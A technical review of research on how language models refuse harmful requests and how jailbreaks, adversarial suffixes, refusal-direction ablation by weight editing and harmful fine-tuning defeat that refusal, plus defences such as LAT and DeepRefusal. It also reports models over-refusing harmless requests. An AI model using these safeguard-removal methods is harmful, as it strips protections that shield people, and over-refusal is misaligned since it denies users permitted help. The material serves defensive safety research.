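Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and calculated the same difference between mean activations that Leong and colleagues used to compare fine-tuning attacks. For each layer and position, this gives a vector r that points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. They kept the r that best controlled refusal on other instructions while barely changing the model's predictions for harmless requests. Because they chose r for its effect on refusal, we can't tell from the subtraction alone what it represents, and they acknowledge that it could stand for harm or danger.

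"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction r removed, they refused far fewer, and a classifier judged many of the answers unsafe. Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

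Other abilities changed little. Scores on most tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic fell by less than 1% on average, although one Qwen model's mathematics score dropped from 48.1% to 41.8%. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test about misconceptions, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, where all 13 models scored between 1.0 and 5.9 percentage points lower. These topics are close to the ones models refuse to discuss, so the lower scores may partly reflect a change in what the models would write.

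A second test weakens the claim that refusal depends entirely on one direction. Arditi and colleagues gave six of the edited models 159 harmful requests, with and without each developer's standard system prompt. Llama 2's prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only calls it a helpful assistant.

| Model without the direction | Harmful answers, standard system prompt | Harmful answers, no system prompt |
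|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The edit had removed the direction completely, yet an instruction in the system prompt still stopped Llama 2 from giving most of the harmful answers. Llama 2 must therefore have some way of avoiding them that doesn't use this direction. The same instruction did little for Qwen, lowering the smallest model's rate of harmful answers only to 75.5%. An attacker who has the weights can avoid this obstacle in either model by leaving out the system prompt.

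### The same edit in activations and in weights

Let r̂ be the refusal direction scaled to length 1. Removing it from an activation x gives

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂.

Take r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). Then r̂ · x = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and

x′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

The result is perpendicular to r̂, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

A transformer builds each activation as a running sum. It starts with the token's embedding, and each part of each layer adds a vector. Suppose x is the sum of two such vectors, (1, 2) and (1, −1). Removing r̂ from each separately gives (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.12, −0.84), which add up to (0.8, −0.6), the same result as removing r̂ from x. Removing the direction from the sum therefore has the same effect as removing it from every vector that goes into the sum.

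Matrices produce the vectors in the sum. If a matrix W writes Wt when it receives t, then the altered matrix

W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀW

writes the same vector with its r̂ component removed. The layers between these matrices are not linear, but this doesn't break the equivalence. If someone alters every matrix that writes to the sum, including the embedding matrix, the first layer receives exactly what it would have received if the activations had been edited instead. It therefore computes the same thing and passes the same sum to the second layer, and so on to the end.

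This equivalence holds for every token of every prompt, whereas the rank-one formula that converts a jailbreak into a weight change works for one activation at a time. The equivalence also connects the refusal direction to the basin. If a model's activations have 4,096 dimensions and a matrix's weights are spread evenly over them, removing r̂ changes the matrix by 1/64 of its length, or about 1.6%. Peng and colleagues shifted Llama 2's layers at random by up to half their length, and on average the model still refused most harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction is therefore one of the rare small weight changes that do great damage.

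However, both of these edits require control of the model. The algebra can't show whether prompts and harmful training act on the same direction.

### What suffixes do to the direction

Arditi and colleagues examined only one adversarial suffix on one model, the smallest Qwen. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the end of the prompt, the activations for the plain requests pointed strongly along the refusal direction, and the random suffixes made little difference. With the adversarial suffix, the activations resembled those for harmless requests. The eight attention heads (the units that make up the attention part of a layer) that normally contributed most to the refusal direction then drew mainly on the suffix instead of the request.

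*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* provides much broader evidence. For each of four models with 1 to 13 billion weights, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues used GCG to make 10,000 suffixes, then tried them on requests they were not built for. They measured how far each suffix pushed the activation away from refusal:

push = r · (activation without the suffix) − r · (activation with it).

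In three of the models, this push predicted success better than the other two factors measured, which were how strongly the original request activated the direction and how far the suffix moved the activation in other directions. In Vicuna, how strongly the request activated the direction mattered more than the push. With the other factors at their averages, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 3 in Llama 3.2 and about 37 in Llama 2.

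Some correlation of this kind was almost inevitable. The model chooses its first word using the activations at the end of the prompt, so any prompt that turns a refusal into compliance has to change them, whatever the original cause. A better test is to suppress the direction deliberately. When the researchers rewarded GCG for suppressing it more, the attack's success rate on new requests to Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at best, and stronger rewards lowered it. Rewarding movement perpendicular to the direction also helped at first, though that test was much smaller. Suppressing the direction seems to contribute to these attacks' success but not to fully explain it.

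### How safety training marks unsafe requests

The refusal direction doesn't explain how safety training makes a model treat unsafe requests differently. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied this in small transformers trained on an artificial language, where the researchers could control which inputs were unsafe. Each input combined a task with text generated by a random grammar. The task was a rule for replacing each symbol in the text with another. Neither half was unsafe alone, just as "design" and "bomb" are each acceptable in some requests but "design a bomb" is not. Safety training taught the models to answer unsafe combinations with a special empty token, which represented a refusal.

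Jain and colleagues then compared a weight matrix before and after safety training. They found that the difference, ΔW, responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones. Its outputs lay mostly in the null space of Wᵀ, the set of vectors perpendicular to everything the original matrix W can produce.

For example, suppose W can only produce vectors along the first axis of a plane, such as (3, 0). The null space of Wᵀ is then the second axis. If ΔW writes only to that axis, and only when it detects an unsafe pattern, a safe input still produces (3, 0), while an unsafe one might produce (3, 2). Later layers can use the second number to trigger a refusal. A jailbreak that hides the unsafe pattern produces (3, 0), so the model answers as if the request were safe.

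Successful jailbreaks behaved this way in the artificial language. Some combined a safe task with an unsafe one, some used an unfamiliar symbol for a familiar task (like translating a request into a language that safety training didn't cover), and some added optimised embeddings. ΔW had little effect on any of them, and the stronger attacks produced activations closer to those of safe inputs. Moving the weights further along ΔW than training had moved them made one model more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe inputs.

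The null-space result is less striking than it sounds, because the matrices involved have more outputs than inputs. In Llama 3 8B they map 4,096 inputs to 14,336 outputs, so at least 10,240 output dimensions are out of reach, and even a random change would have about 85% of its length in the null space. The comparison with ordinary instruction training is more informative, because that training wrote much less to the null space than safety training did.

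Jain and colleagues found similar clusters of safe and unsafe requests in Llama 2 and Llama 3. In these experiments they compared the chat models with base models, which had learned neither to follow instructions nor to refuse, so safety training alone does not explain the difference between them.

They also measured how sharply a model's output changes with its input. Safety training made their models less sensitive around unsafe inputs, and the methods that reduced sensitivity most were the hardest to attack. A jailbreak can therefore succeed by moving the activations to a region the model treats as safe, even if the model's response to the plain request is stable. This could also explain why persuasive prompts work.

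If safety training adds a small change that responds to patterns formed earlier, then which jailbreaks work should depend on pre-training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 base models with a billion weights each, from three pre-training runs on each of 25 datasets. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, and measured how often each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts got past refusal. After correction for sampling noise, the results for two copies of the same base model had an average correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate pre-training runs on the same data, and 0.779 when the data differed too. Random differences between pre-training runs therefore had a large effect on which jailbreaks worked. Jain and colleagues' account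 would predict this, but other accounts might too.

The account is harder to extend to fine-tuning attacks. An attacker could in principle train the model until ΔW is gone, but Chen and colleagues found that harmful training moved Qwen's weights by less than 0.3% of the distance between the base model and the chat model, so it can't have reversed more than a tiny part of the earlier training.

### One direction or several

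Averaging activations can produce only one direction per layer and position, so it can't show whether other directions also work. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead used gradients to search for vectors that cause refusal when added and compliance when removed, with little effect on harmless requests. The directions they found did less damage than Arditi and colleagues' direction, with a 40% smaller drop in TruthfulQA performance on average.

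They then looked for whole regions of such vectors. Starting from n perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_n, they considered every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_n b_n, with no λ below zero.

These combinations form a cone. Every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model tested had cones of up to five dimensions whose directions controlled refusal, though less reliably as the number of dimensions grew.

A cone might still represent a single mechanism, because removing one direction changes what later layers compute and can weaken another direction, even one perpendicular to it. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that hardly affect each other in any layer, and found several. In a small Gemma model, each additional direction they removed raised the attack success rate, and removing four or more worked better than removing the original direction. A prompt can also suppress at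 least one of these directions, since suffixes optimised to do so jailbroke the model 36% of the time.

This rules out a strict reading of "a single direction", but some of the new directions may not be part of how the model normally refuses. Searching through thousands of dimensions for anything that causes compliance is an attack, and may find ways around refusal. The researchers also trained all the directions towards the same target answers, which they had produced using the original direction. They acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

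The shared explanation requires refusal to depend on few directions, and five is still few compared with the 1,536 to 5,120 numbers in each activation vector of the Qwen models tested. Removing five perpendicular directions from the activations is also still equivalent to altering the weight matrices, except that the change to each matrix can now have a rank of up to five.

Models also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as missing information or a task they cannot perform. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in a Gemma model. Most pairs of directions were about 53 to 66 degrees apart (cosines of 0.4 to 0.6), and some were nearly perpendicular. When they removed the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the model still declined 30% to 50% of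 the requests it should decline for other reasons. This does little to weaken the explanation, which only needs to cover harmful requests. Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports results that conflict more sharply with the single-direction explanation. In Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, a classifier that used the whole activation predicted refusal better than the best single direction did, and steering along one direction failed. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, removing any single attention head did not stop any refusals. This last result is consistent with a single direction, because many heads can write to it and replace one another. The failed steering is harder to reconcile with Wollschläger and colleagues'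 results on the same family, though they also found that using most directions computed from averages in Qwen 2.5 had severe side effects.

Refusal may depend on few directions partly because models learn to refuse in few ways. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) followed a one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model through its published training stages. A working refusal direction appeared when the model was first trained on example answers and changed little afterwards. The study also finds that training on refusals with more varied openings can make removing the direction less effective. If so, the narrow set of openings behind shallow alignment may also help produce the single direction.

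### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Arditi and colleagues call the result of their subtraction a refusal direction, while Leong and colleagues treat it as a signal of harmfulness. Both names fit, because a chat model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so the two averages differ in both harmfulness and refusal. The distinction matters for fine-tuning attacks because Leong and colleagues' persona attack made Llama 2 comply while leaving their signal intact, which would be puzzling if that signal controlled refusal.

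Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), the first comes from activations at the end of the user's instruction and the second from activations at the tokens that follow it. Adding the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the models' assessment of the request. Zhao and colleagues also found that training models to accept harmful instructions barely affected the harmfulness signal. A detector based on this signal matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 and remained robust to fine-tuning attacks.

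Harmful training thus seems to break the link between recognising harm and refusing. Some jailbreaks do the same, since the harmfulness signal can persist under them. But the jailbreaks in Jain and colleagues' experiments instead made unsafe inputs look safe to the model. *HARC* (2026) finds both kinds of failure, with jailbreaks suppressing either the refusal direction or the harmfulness direction before the model generates any output. Different classes of attack do so in distinguishable ways. The explanation from internal directions therefore needs two mechanisms, one for fine-tuning and some jailbreaks, and another for jailbreaks that disguise the harm.

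### Refusal in multiple-choice questions

Models often refuse a dangerous question when it is open-ended but answer it when it is multiple-choice. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used this difference to test the refusal direction without an optimised suffix. They took 3,668 questions about biology, chemistry and hacking from a standard test of hazardous knowledge and gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B each question with and without its four possible answers.

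Llama mostly refused the questions when they were open-ended, and its activations had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. When the same questions were multiple-choice, the similarity was only 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The instruction to reply with a single letter caused most of the change, and it cut the probability of a typical first word of a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05. An ordinary, readable instruction can therefore suppress the refusal direction, as GCG suffixes can.

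The causal evidence is weaker. Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to choosing a letter, expecting refusal to return. In Llama, the probability of the refusal word rose from about 0.008 to 0.05, only about a tenth of what the instruction had removed. In Qwen, it stayed near zero. Qwen's cosines were close to zero in both formats, and the comparison used only 67 refused questions, so the result is clear for only one model.

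Shallow alignment predicts much the same outcome, because a model that follows an instruction to answer with one letter can't open with "I cannot". The two explanations are compatible if the refusal direction is what normally makes a refusal the most likely opening.

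## Whether the two weaknesses vary together across models

If jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks exploit the same weakness, models that are harder to jailbreak should also tend to keep their safeguards longer under fine-tuning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on 65 models in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. The success of some tampering attacks on a model predicted how well jailbreak prompts would work on it, but the strongest fine-tuning attacks were not among the best predictors.

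### What a correlation can show

Suppose F is a weakness that helps both attacks, and each attack's success also depends on causes of its own:

jailbreak success = aF + other causes

fine-tuning success = bF + other causes.

If F and both success rates are scaled to have a variance of 1, and the other causes are unrelated, the correlation between the two success rates is ab. If F accounts for half the variation in each, a and b are both √0.5 and the correlation is 0.5. The same arithmetic applies if F is something other than a weakness in refusal, such as the ability to write a coherent answer, so a correlation is evidence of a common cause but doesn't identify it.

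A low correlation is also hard to interpret, because measurement error pulls correlations towards zero. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman gave the formula that Chang and colleagues used to correct their comparisons of jailbroken models:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(ρ₁ρ₂),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, meaning how well each correlates with a repeat of itself. If both reliabilities are 0.6, two perfectly related weaknesses will appear to have a correlation of 0.6.

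Models score similarly under fine-tuning attacks, which makes the reliability of those scores low. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models and tried 40 settings for each pair of attack and model. They scored answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness, and rejected any attack that made a model lose more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its most effective attack, and the undefended models with seven or eight billion weights all scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Suppose the true scores of these undefended models had a standard deviation of 0.01 and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 0.02. The reliability would be 0.01² / (0.01² + 0.02²) = 0.2, so even if the true scores correlated perfectly with a flawlessly measured jailbreak rate, the observed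 correlation would be only 0.45.

Jailbreak rates vary more, but they depend on details of the test. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed the system prompt while keeping each model's weights and the attack fixed. With the default prompt, one attack succeeded on 2% of requests to the smallest Llama 2 and 14% of requests to the 13-billion-weight version. When the prompt described a conscientious personality, the rates were 58% and 14%, which reversed the ranking. A correlation based on one jailbreak rate per model could therefore change with an ordinary system prompt, though the experiment did not test changes to the weights.

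### Sixty-five versions of Llama 3

Che and colleagues studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. They applied eight methods for removing dangerous biological knowledge to the Llama 3 chat model with eight billion weights, and saved eight versions during training with each method. Adding one published model brought the total to 65. They tested each version on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores about 25%, and measured how many percentage points each attack added to the score.

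This differs from breaking refusal, because a model can't give an answer that has been erased from its weights, even if it no longer refuses. In practice the difference was smaller, because most of the methods seem to have hidden the knowledge instead of erasing it. One training step on 64 harmless biology texts raised scores by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and a single step could hardly have taught the models that much biology.

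Five of the 11 attacks changed only the prompt. They were GCG, AutoPrompt, two other automated searches and a prefix written by hand. The other six, which Che and colleagues call tampering, were:

- adding an optimised perturbation to the embeddings
- adding one to the activations of an early layer
- pruning, which set the least important 15% of weights to zero
- LoRA training on ordinary Wikipedia text
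- LoRA training on biology papers
- training all the weights on biology papers.

The embedding and activation attacks don't change the weights, so only the last four provide direct evidence about whether weight changes and prompts exploit the same weakness.

The table gives scores for the most successful version from each unlearning method. The original Llama 3 scored 70%.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
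|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Across these eight versions, the gains from the best prompt attack and the best tampering attack have a correlation of about 0.4. Eight unrelated pairs would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about three times in ten. Without the ELM row, the correlation is below 0.1.

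### Three components and 89% of the variance

Che and colleagues also tabulated the gain from each attack on each of the 65 models and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted combination of attacks on which the models differ most, then the combination that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. Three combinations accounted for 89% of the variance. They conclude that the attacks exploit models through related mechanisms.

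The 89% figure does not by itself show that the attacks are related, because Che and colleagues did not rescale them to have equal variance, and fine-tuning produced much larger gains than prompts did. With 11 unrelated attacks of equal variance, three components would explain only 27% of the variance. They would explain 86% if the attacks were still unrelated but the gains from the two kinds of training on biology papers had a standard deviation of 15 points and the other nine had one of 3 points. The first component in the real data mainly separates those two fine-tuning attacks from everything else, as it would if they varied the most.

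The five prompt attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another, so they measured nearly the same thing. The tampering attacks had weaker and more varied correlations, both with the prompt attacks and with each other. The tampering attacks that correlated most strongly with the prompt attacks were the embedding and activation perturbations, pruning, and training on Wikipedia text.

Neither of the weight changes on that list targeted the hidden knowledge. Pruning removes weights that seem unimportant, and Wikipedia text has little to do with hazardous biology. When attacks were grouped by similarity, both fell beside the prompt attacks that don't use gradients. This suggests that if a mild, untargeted change to the weights brings the knowledge back, a prompt often can too. Training on biology papers seems to succeed whether or not a prompt can reach the knowledge. The two kinds of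 fragility may therefore be more strongly linked for incidental weight changes than for the deliberate ones that matter most in an attack.

Some of the correlation could come from how Che and colleagues measured success. A version saved early in unlearning may retain most of its biology knowledge, which leaves little for any attack to recover, while a later version leaves more. The gains from different attacks can then rise together just because some versions had lost more knowledge. Che and colleagues gave more weight to versions that had unlearned well without losing other abilities, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

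### Fine-tuning as a cautious estimate

The better of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack in 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues therefore propose fine-tuning as a cautious test for closed models too. Evaluators can't foresee every future jailbreak, but they can fine-tune the model and treat the result as a probable upper limit on what prompt attacks will achieve.

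Fine-tuning can give a cautious estimate of a model's vulnerability to prompts even if the two weaknesses are uncorrelated. If prompts added 2 points to every model's score and fine-tuning added 40, the estimate would always be cautious, but it would not show which models were easier to jailbreak. Several methods in the table come close to this pattern. Representation rerouting and RMU with latent adversarial training reached 66% and 64% under tampering, but prompts added 2 points to one and 7 to the other.

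A tougher test used attacks that most of the research team could not see, supplied by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Correlations with these attacks were weaker, although pruning and Wikipedia training still predicted their success. Fine-tuning matched or beat the institute's attacks in 60 of the 65 models. The team also tried to predict scores on another biology test, from the institute, after removing the part that the original test already predicted. Most tampering attacks predicted the remainder only weakly, but pruning and Wikipedia training were again exceptions.

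Tampering attacks added some information to the prompt attacks. Che and colleagues used each model's results under four attacks to predict its worst result under any prompt attack, and tested the predictions on unlearning methods left out of the calculation. The correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four attacks could include tampering attacks. This did not consistently improve predictions for the average prompt attack, which other prompt attacks already predicted well.

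Che and colleagues repeated the study on refusal, using nine published variants of the same Llama 3 model. The developers of eight variants wanted the model to refuse, while the developer of the ninth had trained it to comply with everything. Three components explained 96% of the variance, but nine models can differ along at most eight components, so a high share is easy to reach. Tampering success did not clearly correlate with the success of the five prompt attacks, but it did correlate with the success of Cascade, a commercial attack that spreads a jailbreak over several messages. This is slight evidence because there were only nine models, and the one that already complied may account for some of the correlation, since no attack could add much to its harmful answers.

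### Jailbreaks used as training patterns

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared jailbreaks instead of models. In jailbreak-tuning, an attacker adds the same jailbreak to every harmful request in the training data and to the requests sent to the trained model. The researchers usually trained on 100 harmful examples hidden among 4,900 harmless ones, and tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that customers could fine-tune. They scored answers from 0 to 1 in the same way as Hossain and colleagues.

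Jailbreaks that worked better as prompts on the original models also tended to work better as training patterns. Murphy and colleagues describe the correlation as considerable and show it with trend lines. The correlation held when they excluded jailbreaks that scored zero as prompts. They warn that they had few data points, especially for jailbreaks that worked well as prompts. They don't know what causes the relationship.

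Part of the link between a jailbreak's score as a prompt and its score as a training pattern is built into the comparison, because the jailbreak is present in both tests. If it already works on the original model, it will probably still help after training. Answer quality may also contribute, because some of the jailbreaks ask for answers in a cipher or a language with little training data, which tends to make the answers worse. Such a jailbreak can score low in both tests even when the model doesn't refuse.

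A good jailbreak may reduce the amount of training needed to make a model harmful. Both attacks lower the loss on a compliant answer, so if the prompt has already lowered it, the weights need to change less. The advantage should then be largest when training is limited, which roughly matches the results for two open-weight models. At the lowest and highest amounts of training, all the attacks did about equally well. In between, training with jailbreaks that emphasise helpfulness over caution made the models harmful sooner than training with plain harmful examples. If this explanation is right, prompts and weight changes can substitute for each other even if they act on different parts of the model.

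Other results don't fit a simple link between the two weaknesses. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on harmful examples alone brought it to a harmfulness score of about 0.35, and adding an innocuous instruction about writing style raised the score to at least 0.7. Those style instructions don't jailbreak a model on their own. Meaningless trigger phrases also made several models more harmful, though not consistently in Llama and Qwen. A phrase can therefore make a fine-tuning attack much more effective even if it doesn't work as a jailbreak prompt.

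### Jailbreaking models after ordinary training

Since harmless training can weaken refusal of plain requests, it might also make jailbreaks more effective. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets and attacked each resulting model with GCG, AutoPrompt and PEZ. The table gives the average success rate of the three attacks.

| Training data | Average attack success |
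|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.8% |
| Engineering | 20.0% |
| Alpaca | 20.4% |
| Legal | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% |
| First harmful dataset | 42.5% |
| Second harmful dataset | 61.7% |

General abilities hardly changed. The increases in failures after harmless training are small and could easily be chance. In 240 trials (three attacks on each of 80 requests), the original model failed 45 times, the engineering model 48 times, and the legal and cybersecurity models 52 times each. The increases after harmful training are large, but a model that has learned to comply with harmful requests may do so without a jailbreak, so they don't show that its resistance to jailbreaks weakened separately.

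Pandey and colleagues then looked for features of the training data that predicted attack success. They used rank correlations, which compare how the datasets rank on each feature with how they rank on success rate. Attacks succeeded more often after training on data with longer answers (0.71), more toxic requests (0.71), more toxic answers (0.70) and more varied wording in the requests (0.61). They succeeded less often when requests had a more positive tone (−0.66) or answers had more varied wording (−0.71). Similarity in meaning between requests and answers was almost uncorrelated with success.

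These features may mainly separate the harmful datasets from the rest. Answers in the two harmful datasets average 123 and 374 tokens, compared with 46 to 65 in the legal, Alpaca and engineering data, and are also more toxic and repetitive. The reported p-values match a sample of 18, which counts the three attacks on each model as separate cases, but every feature has only six values. With six cases, a rank correlation of 0.71 has a p-value of about 0.11, which is too high to rule out chance. To learn whether answer length itself matters, a researcher would have to vary it while keeping the topic and harmfulness the same.

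Pandey and colleagues also estimate that 93% of the effect of toxic requests occurs through changes in the model's activations during training. This estimate has the same problem, because it treats differences between six existing datasets as if the researchers had varied each feature independently.

### Other explanations for the correlations

All 65 of Che and colleagues' models come from the same pre-trained Llama 3. Because this origin is the same for every model, it can't create a correlation among them, but it limits how far the result applies. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in their models' average jailbreak success rates to the choice of pre-training data, 32% to differences between pre-training runs on the same data, and 19% to the order of examples in later training. Che and colleagues varied only the later training, and varied it far more than Chang and colleagues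 did, so the 19% doesn't apply to their models. But their study can't show whether differences that arise in pre-training affect vulnerability to both attacks.

Those differences can depend on the exact pre-training run. Chang and colleagues repeated one run with the same data, data order and starting weights, but tiny numerical differences in the computation still led to a different model. After safety training, the per-prompt success rates of jailbreaks on the original and repeated runs had an average correlation of 0.844, barely above the 0.814 for runs that started differently. This connects weights to jailbreaks, but it doesn't imply that the same weights determine how the model responds to fine-tuning.

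The shared origin also reduces the effective sample size. Eight versions saved during one training run are closely related, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that their data points are not independent. With 65 independent models, a correlation above about 0.24 would be unlikely to arise by chance. If each method effectively counted as one model, that threshold would be about 0.71.

Differences in models' general quality can also make the two weaknesses correlate. Che and colleagues' models struggled to write fluently after GradDiff and TAR, and a damaged model may seem to resist every attack because it can no longer answer well. Hossain and colleagues found a milder effect. After tampering, Llama 3's chat versions refused about as often as the base versions but got higher harmfulness scores, apparently because they wrote better answers. Qwen3's chat versions scored lower than the base versions,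 partly because they refused more and partly because their answers were worse. Measuring refusal and answer quality separately would show how much each contributes to a correlation.

The choice of attacks also matters. Five prompt attacks that correlate at 0.78 or more provide little more variety than one, which may be why the institute's attacks were harder to predict. A single jailbreak is an even poorer guide. Chang and colleagues ranked 91 jailbreak templates on each model and found that models from different pre-training runs on the same data shared the same best template in only 27% of pairs. When models differed only in the order of examples in later training, 67% of pairs shared the same best template.

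Weaker fine-tuning attacks would make the comparison more informative by restoring some of the variation between models. When Hossain and colleagues limited training to 64 steps with 2% harmful data, an undefended Llama 3 chat model reached a score of 0.39, while its base version and a Qwen3 model each reached 0.56. A study could compare the results of such limited training with those of several different kinds of jailbreak, using models from many pre-training runs. None of these studies did that for refusal.

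## Whether defending against one attack protects against the other

If jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks exploit the same weakness, repairing it should make both harder, even if the repair was designed to stop only one. Defences can therefore be used to test the shared explanations. Deeper alignment training almost ended prefilling on Llama 2, but harmful fine-tuning still worked on 55.2% of requests. AsFT restrains later fine-tuning and the Gaussian-augmented optimiser reduces forgetting, but results on those tasks can't show whether either method makes jailbreaks harder.

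These experiments are easy to misread. A defence against one attack may fail against the other even when both exploit the same weakness, because it blocks only one route to it. A defence may also seem to protect against both because it has damaged the model's general abilities, or because it came with extra refusal training that would have helped by itself. A good test needs a check on ordinary abilities and a comparison model that received the same extra training without the rest of the defence.

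### Training against perturbed activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies adversarial training to a model's activations instead of its inputs. For each harmful request x, the software searches for the perturbation δ to the activations that most increases the loss on a refusal, then trains the weights to refuse despite it. It chooses θ to minimise the average of

max −log p(refusal | x, activations + δ, θ), over perturbations δ no longer than ε.

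With latent adversarial training (LAT), the developer doesn't have to guess which prompts attackers will write, because every jailbreak has to act through the model's activations. Weight changes also act through the activations, so LAT could in principle help against both jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, compared Llama 3 8B with a version trained with LAT. GCG's success rate fell from 24% to 2%, and prefilling's from 86.8% to zero. An attack that disguises requests as coding tasks still worked 49.2% of the time, down from 87.1%. But removing the refusal direction worked 91.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% on the original model.

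That last result is surprising, because removing a direction is itself a change to the activations. A likely reason is that LAT limits the size of its perturbations, while the removal acts at every layer and every token. An attacker can make the same removal by editing the weights, so LAT's protection extended to several kinds of input but not to this weight edit. LAT also lowered the model's score on GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark, from 75.4% to 60.4%.

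Adding LAT to RMU, one of the unlearning methods Che and colleagues tested, barely changed how much hidden biology knowledge either prompts or tampering recovered. But a method that helps a model refuse requests may not help suppress its knowledge.

### Removing the refusal direction at random during training

Xie and colleagues designed their own defence, DeepRefusal, around the attack that defeated LAT. They calculate the refusal direction r̂ once, from the original model. While training the model to refuse harmful requests, they remove that direction at random from the activation h at each layer and token:

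h′ = h − q m (r̂ · h) r̂.

Here q is 0 or 1 for the whole layer, m is 0 or 1 for the token, and each equals 1 with probability 0.5. Training therefore removes the direction from any given layer and token about a quarter of the time, so the model has to learn to refuse without relying on it. Some training answers also begin with 20 to 25 harmful tokens before the refusal, as in deeper alignment training.

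The researchers tested these two ingredients separately on Llama 3 8B. The table gives attack success rates.

| Training | Prefilling | Removing the refusal direction | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 86.8% | 92.5% | 24% |
| Ordinary refusals | 82.7% | 83.5% | 62% |
| Refusals after harmful beginnings | 3.0% | 77.7% | 50% |
| Random removal of the direction | 83.7% | 0.0% | 50% |
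| Both | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2% |

Training on harmful beginnings stopped prefilling but did little against attacks on the refusal direction. Random removal protected against those attacks but did little against prefilling. This is strong evidence that the two attacks exploit different weaknesses, at least in this model, and it counts against treating shallow alignment and the refusal direction as two descriptions of the same fault.

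GCG attacks rarely succeeded only when the training included both ingredients, perhaps because an optimised suffix can exploit whichever weakness remains. The GCG results call for some caution because they cover only 100 requests, and ordinary refusal training somehow made the attack more successful.

DeepRefusal also carried over to prompts unlike any in its training. The coding attack's success rate fell from 87.1% to 0.2% on Llama 3, but on a Mistral model it was still 73.5%. On Llama 2, removing the original refusal direction no longer worked at all, but removing a direction recalculated from the defended model succeeded 36.9% of the time. An evaluator who tried only the original direction would have missed this weakness. On Llama 3 with Circuit Breakers, the original direction was the stronger attack, succeeding 48% of the time compared with 1.2% for the recalculated one.

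DeepRefusal makes models refuse too much. In a later test by Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, it raised the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that Llama 3 refused from 5% to 48%. Xie and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning attacks, so their results can't show whether a model that refuses without its usual refusal direction also resists harmful training.

### Training a model to withstand harmful training

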